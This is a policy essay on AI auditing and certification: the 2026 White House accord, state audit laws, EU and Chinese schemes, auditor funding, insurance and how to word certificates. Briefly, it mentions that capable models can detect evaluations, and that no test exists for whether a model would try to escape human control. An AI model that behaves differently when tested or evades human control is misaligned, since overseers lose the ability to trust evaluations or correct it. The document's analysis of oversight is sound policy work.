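The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 created no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's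 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

According to Stan, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, a month after their deadline for hiring external auditors. They write those standards themselves, so they may hire auditors before deciding what the auditors should check against. Each auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. On 1 January a company could truthfully announce that it had appointed an independent auditor under a White House accord, before that auditor had examined anything.

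A separate federal process would be even harder for outsiders to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Taking part is voluntary, and only the companies involved would know the details. If one of them advertised that its model had been through federal vetting, customers could not find out what the vetting covered.

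### Who pays the auditor

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who pays | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Risks of an AI system, using methods the IVO proposes | The assessed firm may pay | The fact of the audit is relevant evidence in harm claims |
| Connecticut pilot | Risks the IVO proposes and the state approves | The law does not specify | Admissible in private injury and property claims, within scope |
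| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | The developer | The state and the public get redacted copies |
| Great American AI Act draft | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | The developer hires the IVO | Officials can refer problems to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company hires the auditor | A committee of the company's board receives it |

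California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result. California adds that IVOs may charge only "reasonable market rates", and Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from replacing an honest auditor with a more lenient one the next year. None of these schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund, as Gujarat's reform did.

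Some companies that would face audits have proposed more than the laws require. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer. It also proposed letting evaluators publish criticism of the developer's conduct during the review, subject to confidentiality. A large developer can bear such rules more easily than a small one, so the proposal is not purely generous, but pooled funding would remove an evaluator's incentive to please a paying client.

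### Presumptions in Europe and filing numbers in China

The European Union gives compliance with standards a stronger legal effect than any of these American schemes do. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. If a system follows a European standard that the EU has formally listed, officials must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An official who disagrees has to show where the system falls short. For hiring software and most other high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses the system itself and then attaches the CE mark. PIP's breast implants carried the same mark, but they had an outside certifier.

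The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. European standards bodies have written a quality-management standard for the Act. If the EU lists it, a provider that follows it would be presumed to meet the Act's requirements for its management system, but not the separate requirement that its software be accurate. A buyer could easily miss the distinction. Providers must also register most high-risk systems in a largely public EU database, and they supply the entries themselves, as Australian companies do for listed medicines. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems, so it will be some time before court rulings show how readily judges set the presumption aside.

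China's register operates under a 2022 regulation. Companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion must file details with the internet regulator, including their own assessment of the algorithm, within ten working days of launching the service. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display prominently on its website or app. This puts an official number on the service itself, whereas California's number appears only in the auditor's advertising. Users cannot tell from the Chinese number that the company assessed its own algorithm.

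### What supporters promise

Supporters of the American laws sometimes promise more than the texts contain. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that Connecticut companies would be able to earn "seals of approval". Section 33 does not mention a seal, though an IVO could design one. Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, wrote in a press release on another bill containing Connecticut's pilot that IVOs would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. Under the Public Act, the IVOs propose the acceptable levels of risk and the state approves them. A buyer who thinks officials chose the overdose limit will trust the mark more than one who knows the certifier chose it.

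Fathom's description fit an earlier draft better. A summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) shows that the pilot was then meant to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which are standards that the state sets. Something similar happened in California, where the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, told legislators that the state would set "desired public-interest outcomes" and that accredited experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. This fairly described the July version, but the signed law sets no outcomes. Press releases and letters of support stay online after a bill changes, so a buyer who looks up an IVO may find a description of a version of the law that never passed.

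The Illinois law's supporters described it more accurately. The Illinois Senate Democrats listed independent audits among the developers' duties. According to StateScoop, the governor's office said that outsiders would evaluate "AI safety practices", which is close to the law's text as long as readers notice that a company's practices are different from its models.

Advocates also compare AI auditors with accountants. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* observes that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's. That collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors. AI auditors have a similar role to accountants but weaker standards to apply. Accountants check a company's figures against detailed rules that the company must follow, whereas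 the coalition acknowledges that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks, from NIST, is entirely voluntary.

Businesses that opposed California's bills expected courts to use audits too. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for clear standards so that companies, the public and the courts could rely on auditors' reports. The request is reasonable, but a court that relies on a report gives it the legal weight that SB 813's early shield would have granted automatically.

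Supporters could reply that the auditing profession will improve once laws create demand for it, and that early promises should be judged by results. In Connecticut, the department must evaluate the pilot with the University of Connecticut by the end of 2028, and the evaluation may consider whether the scheme met its targets for reducing harm. That is 18 months after the pilot begins, a short time to count rare injuries. IVOs must share data with the department, but section 33 does not require any from developers that stay out, so the evaluators may have no data on unverified models to compare with the verified ones.

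## Designs that keep a certificate within its evidence

American lawmakers have left much of the design of AI certificates to officials. California's agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked experts to advise by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Officials still have time to choose designs that bring a certificate's claim closer to its evidence.

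### Refusing a mark where no valid test exists

Certifiers can decline to certify a property when nobody has a valid test for it. No other remedy fixes an invalid test, such as bite-mark comparison. In AI, a certifier could certify how often a chatbot recommends an overdose, but not that a model would never try to escape human control, because evaluators have no settled way to measure that.

Someone first has to decide whether a test is valid. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation method needs empirical evidence of its own effectiveness. Certifiers could gather some of this evidence by planting faults. Engineers could prepare 40 versions of the medicines chatbot, 20 sound and 20 with various dangerous faults, and give them to testers who do not know which are which. If the testers reject 10 of the faulty versions and 10 of the sound ones, the test is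 no better than chance. If they reject 18 faulty versions and one sound one, the test works for those kinds of fault, though it might miss kinds the engineers did not think to plant.

Britain's Professional Standards Authority came close to this rule when it began asking registers for evidence of public benefit. The Society of Homeopaths left soon afterwards, but a register that covers reiki passed, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who applies it. A certifier that earns a fee for each certificate has a reason to find every test valid, so a public body without that income should decide which tests are valid.

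If certifiers refuse to certify what nobody can yet test, a developer that has worked hard on such a problem gets no mark for it. Buyers need not lose much, though, since evaluators can still publish what they tried and found, as METR did at OpenAI.

Certifiers find it harder to refuse a certificate when certification is compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would set up licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). A column in Fortune (2026) supports the bill because IVOs would judge whether a company's safety framework really keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Where no valid test of such a risk exists, an IVO needs to be able to say that it cannot tell. Accountants can already do this by issuing a disclaimer of opinion when they cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts.

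### Narrowing the claim

A certifier can print the exact claim, the version tested and an expiry date next to the mark. This makes it harder for readers to infer too much and for a company to use an old result to sell a new product. The experiments on drug warnings and supplement notices suggest that a disclaimer works best when it contradicts a specific mistake, so a certifier should contradict the mistake readers are most likely to make. For the medicines chatbot, the certifier should state that nobody tested its advice on combining drugs.

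The certificate's claim also has to describe the whole system. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* endorses OpenAI's advice that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget around it, and compares testing a model alone to "crash-testing the engine, not the car". Conversation length matters too, because typical evaluations use a handful of prompts while real failures emerge over interactions that sometimes last hundreds of turns, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

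AI products can change quickly, so a certificate should lapse when the model or its tools change, even before its expiry date. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and became able to interpret and generate images. Outsiders can also change what a model does. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT ran language models repeatedly to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit had tested for.

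The main cost is repeated testing. If the chatbot company updates its model 40 times a year, a certifier could cheaply rerun the same 300 questions after each update, but the company could then train the chatbot on them. New questions cost more, so quarterly retesting may be a reasonable compromise for small updates.

Narrow claims also make it easy for companies to choose only what they can pass. A chatbot that does badly in Spanish could get an accurate certificate that covers only English. The standard should set a minimum scope for each use. For example, a chatbot for hospitals should have to pass in the languages that patients speak.

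*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers that let people rank AI systems. It cites LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings that awards partial credit across several criteria. Buyers find a tier easier to use than a paragraph of limits, but a tier can hide what went wrong. A system that causes overdoses should not be able to make up for them with good record-keeping. A tiered scheme can prevent this by requiring a minimum score on each safety test, and the paper does call for a "risk floor".

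### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine have an incentive to test weakly or report falsely. The best evidence that this incentive can be changed comes from Gujarat, where auditors were randomly assigned to companies and paid from a central fund.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a similar fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

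The companies could still influence a fund they pay for. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money, and that an independent nonprofit should then take charge. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a finding can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Soder, a policy researcher at the European think tank interface, proposes public grants and government evaluators, but public money can also fall short. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is too small to assess models systematically.

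Random assignment of auditors is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke. Few evaluators can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge, and some of those have worked for the developers. A fund might have only three or four qualified teams to choose from, and they would soon know the companies well.

Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by the German TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants, comes from the same tradition, but PIP had chosen it. The implant case is therefore a reason not to let clients choose their inspector, however respected the inspector is.

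### Making an insurer pay for a bad verdict

The boiler association combined inspection with insurance, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes something similar for AI. Its essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs have a reason to be lenient because developers choose and pay them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if their assessments were too lenient. The essay reports that California's SB 813 failed, but Newsom has since signed the bill, in September, without the liability shield. The objection still applies because the signed law lets the assessed firm pay.

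Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of insurance against a catastrophe. An insurer that puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1% a year would charge a little over $1 million. If the true chance is 1%, the insurer loses about $9 million a year on average, while an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

But the insurer may not discover its mistake for a long time. If the annual risk of a claim is 1%, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. Until a claim arrives, the careless insurer looks efficient and wins customers from a careful one.

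Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the outcome depends on the details of the mandate. A broad mandate with policy limits of around $100 million would probably lead insurers to compete on price, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes where they could. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, and an insurer with a $100 million limit would bear only 1% of such a loss.

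Trout prefers a mandate that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, bars these captives and encourages a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist suggest that a mutual could enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and would gain from a larger insurance market, though the research predates the job.

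The historical evidence on insurers is mixed. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one every 20,000. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent in inspectors, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to insurers.

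Cyber insurance is less encouraging. A post on LawAI's site explains that companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers could not tell how often they happened or what they cost. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's losses without making anyone safer. Trout proposes no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which a developer pays whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify clients' security.

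A hospital also learns very little from a developer's insurance unless insurers publish their prices. A developer could advertise that it is "fully insured", and buyers might take this as a sign of safety. The premium per dollar of cover would be more informative, because two insured developers might pay very different amounts.

### Publishing failures and checking certifiers

Readers overestimate a certificate partly because they do not see who failed. Certifiers could publish every application on the day it arrives, and later add whether the applicant passed, failed or withdrew. If they published only final refusals, companies could avoid being listed by withdrawing first. New York's bias audits show why publication is needed, since several employers paid for audits and then kept the results private. Manheim and colleagues point to a precedent in medicine, where the FDA regularly inspects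 drug makers and publishes the results.

Publishing refusals would deter some companies from applying, and a small firm might never recover from a public refusal over a fault it could fix in a week. The certifier could publish the repair and the new result alongside the refusal. A company could also buy a private readiness assessment and apply only when it expected to pass. That is harmless if the company has repaired its product, but not if it has only learned the test questions.

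A pass rate alone is still hard to interpret, because a certifier that passes 95% of applicants may be lax or may attract good ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose periodic reviews of how consistent certifiers are with one another. Officials could do this by secretly sending the same ten faulty systems to each certifier. One that passes 10% of unsafe systems would pass about one of the ten, while one that passes 80% would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing three or fewer. Ten systems would therefore be enough to tell these two certifiers apart, as long as neither recognised the test systems.

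Officials then have to act on the results. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government unit RTAU, recommends removing certifiers that perform badly, because unfounded certificates also damage trust in sound ones. It also says that scandals have sometimes driven reform of sustainability certificates, and urges AI certifiers to make improvements before one occurs.

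### Letting auditors report bad news

An auditor may find a serious fault and be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Even METR had to let OpenAI redact its report. A contract could guarantee the auditor's right to publish its conclusions and let a neutral third party decide which details would help attackers.

Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. A company may also sue independent researchers who test its product without a contract, or close their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for such work.

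An auditor's finances also affect its candour. A member of Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, wrote in a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. Such a loss would threaten the existence of a firm that sells only audits.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that an audited company that documents its weaknesses reveals them to plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids this risk. Voluntary publication therefore puts the more candid company at a disadvantage, which a rule requiring every developer to publish would remove.

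Someone also needs to check the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If a second team repeated one in five AI audits from the start, the total cost of auditing would rise by about 20%. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the tested model so that both teams examined the same system.

### Policing advertisements

A careful certificate does little good if the company shortens it to "certified safe" in a brochure. Certifiers can require by contract that the company display the mark only beside an approved sentence, and can withdraw the mark after misuse. Advertising regulators such as the FTC can also act.

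Before approving a sentence, a certifier could show it to 200 likely buyers and ask what they think was tested. If 60% believe the test covered drug combinations, the sentence needs rewriting. Unlike the test of the arnica label, this survey would measure what buyers infer, and it would cost little compared with an audit.

Enforcement is the weak point, as the Professional Standards Authority found when it checked practitioners' websites. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees will not want to punish them, so an outside body should check a random sample of advertisements each year. That body still could not check what a salesperson tells a hospital manager over the phone.

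### Standards boards and credentials for auditors

Manheim and colleagues want an audit standards board to set methods for the whole field. They argue that separate, fixed standards are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date quickly. A permanent board could revise its methods as models change, and require auditors to examine how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release. The board would mainly help with weak and outdated tests. The evidence for it comes from comparisons with accounting, aviation and medicine, and no one has tried two versions side by side.

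Manheim and colleagues themselves warn that industries can capture the bodies that set their standards. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Such a body would know the technology well, but its members would write the tests they had to pass. Giving most board seats to people with no financial interest in AI companies could limit this conflict of interest.

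Credentials for individual auditors could have the same problem as chiropractors' licences, because a board can check an auditor's diploma without learning whether the auditor's work detects danger. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?*. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about who should accredit them. Some feared that certification would not make auditing consistent enough to improve it.

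Credentials can still keep out incompetent practitioners, and a board can revoke the credentials of dishonest ones. To avoid the licensing problem, an examination could require candidates to find dangerous faults planted in ten unfamiliar systems. This would test their ability to find faults directly, which a multiple-choice paper on risk management cannot do.

### Whether a weak certificate is better than none

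Supporters of certification do not want to wait for all these reforms. In Fathom's model, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to verify them, and companies take part to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal treatment. Fathom wants IVOs to test AI systems directly instead of reading a company's paperwork. Participation would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Its model sensibly separates the builder, tester and standard-setter, but Connecticut's pilot, which Fathom counts as progress, weakens that separation by letting each IVO propose the level of acceptable risk.

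Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that careful companies currently cannot prove that they are careful, like honest sellers in Akerlof's market for used cars. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that they cite, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect certificates to spread through purchasing while legislation catches up, as SOC 2 did when corporate buyers began to demand it.

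Proponents of tiered certification also answer the objection that the tests are not ready. Developers already hold test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers could verify those for a basic tier and require evidence of benefit in use for higher tiers. But in the same paper, the proponents say that current tests examine models instead of deployed systems, capture a single moment, and may mislead because capable models can detect them. The basic tier would therefore rest largely on evidence they consider inadequate. They expect thresholds to rise as methods improve, but that depends on certifiers being willing to disappoint existing clients.

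Critics fear that the basic tier would replace something better. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to examine each major developer from the start, with private verifiers only as a supplement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

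In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, a lax certifier raises the chance that a buyer gets a safe system from 70% to 73.5%. If lawmakers, reassured by the certificates, dropped a rule that would have raised the share of safe systems to 80%, buyers would be worse off than with the rule and no certificate. A strict certifier, which raises the chance to 95.7%, would do better than the rule.

A lax certificate can also do harm without displacing any rule. Suppose 40 hospitals would buy a chatbot without a certificate, and about 12 of them would get an unsafe one. If the certificate persuades 70 hospitals to buy, about 19 would get an unsafe chatbot, but about 51 would get a safe one, up from 28. Whether the certificate does more harm than good depends on how much a safe chatbot helps and how much damage an unsafe one causes.

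The evidence so far on whether voluntary certification displaces stricter rules is mixed. California dropped the liability shield from SB 813, and Illinois made audits compulsory in the same year, so voluntary schemes have not stopped stricter laws. The Professional Standards Authority's mark also became more demanding over time. But the British government used its weak licensing of homeopathic remedies as an argument against a stricter scheme, and the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks New York's audits were too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

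A certificate is most dangerous when the law lets it replace another safeguard, such as a lawsuit or an official inspection. A weak certificate that adds information without removing any duty is probably worth having if buyers can see how weak it is. Lawmakers should not let a certificate replace a duty until someone has shown that the test behind it can find known faults.

### One certificate, rewritten

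Suppose the company that makes the medicines chatbot advertises it as "independently certified safe for patients". Under the designs above, the certificate might instead read:

> In March 2027 we asked version 4.2 of this chatbot 300 new questions about maximum single doses, all in English. It never recommended more than the dose on the label. A chatbot that exceeded the label dose in 1% of its answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of this result. We did not test other languages, combinations of drugs, advice for children or long conversations, so this certificate does not cover those uses. An independent fund chose and paid us. We have tested 11 chatbots against this standard and refused to certify four. This certificate ends on 30 June 2027, or as soon as the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

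For an advertisement, the certifier could approve a shorter version: "Passed a test of 300 English dosing questions in March 2027. Not tested on drug combinations." The company would probably prefer its original slogan, and a rival with a vaguer certificate might win some sales. But the precise version is more useful to a hospital manager. If patients ask 2,000 dosing questions a month, the manager can calculate that the test does not rule out as many as 20 dangerous answers a month, and can ask a pharmacist to review the chatbot's answers. If many of the patients speak Spanish, the manager knows to ask for a test in Spanish before installing the chatbot.
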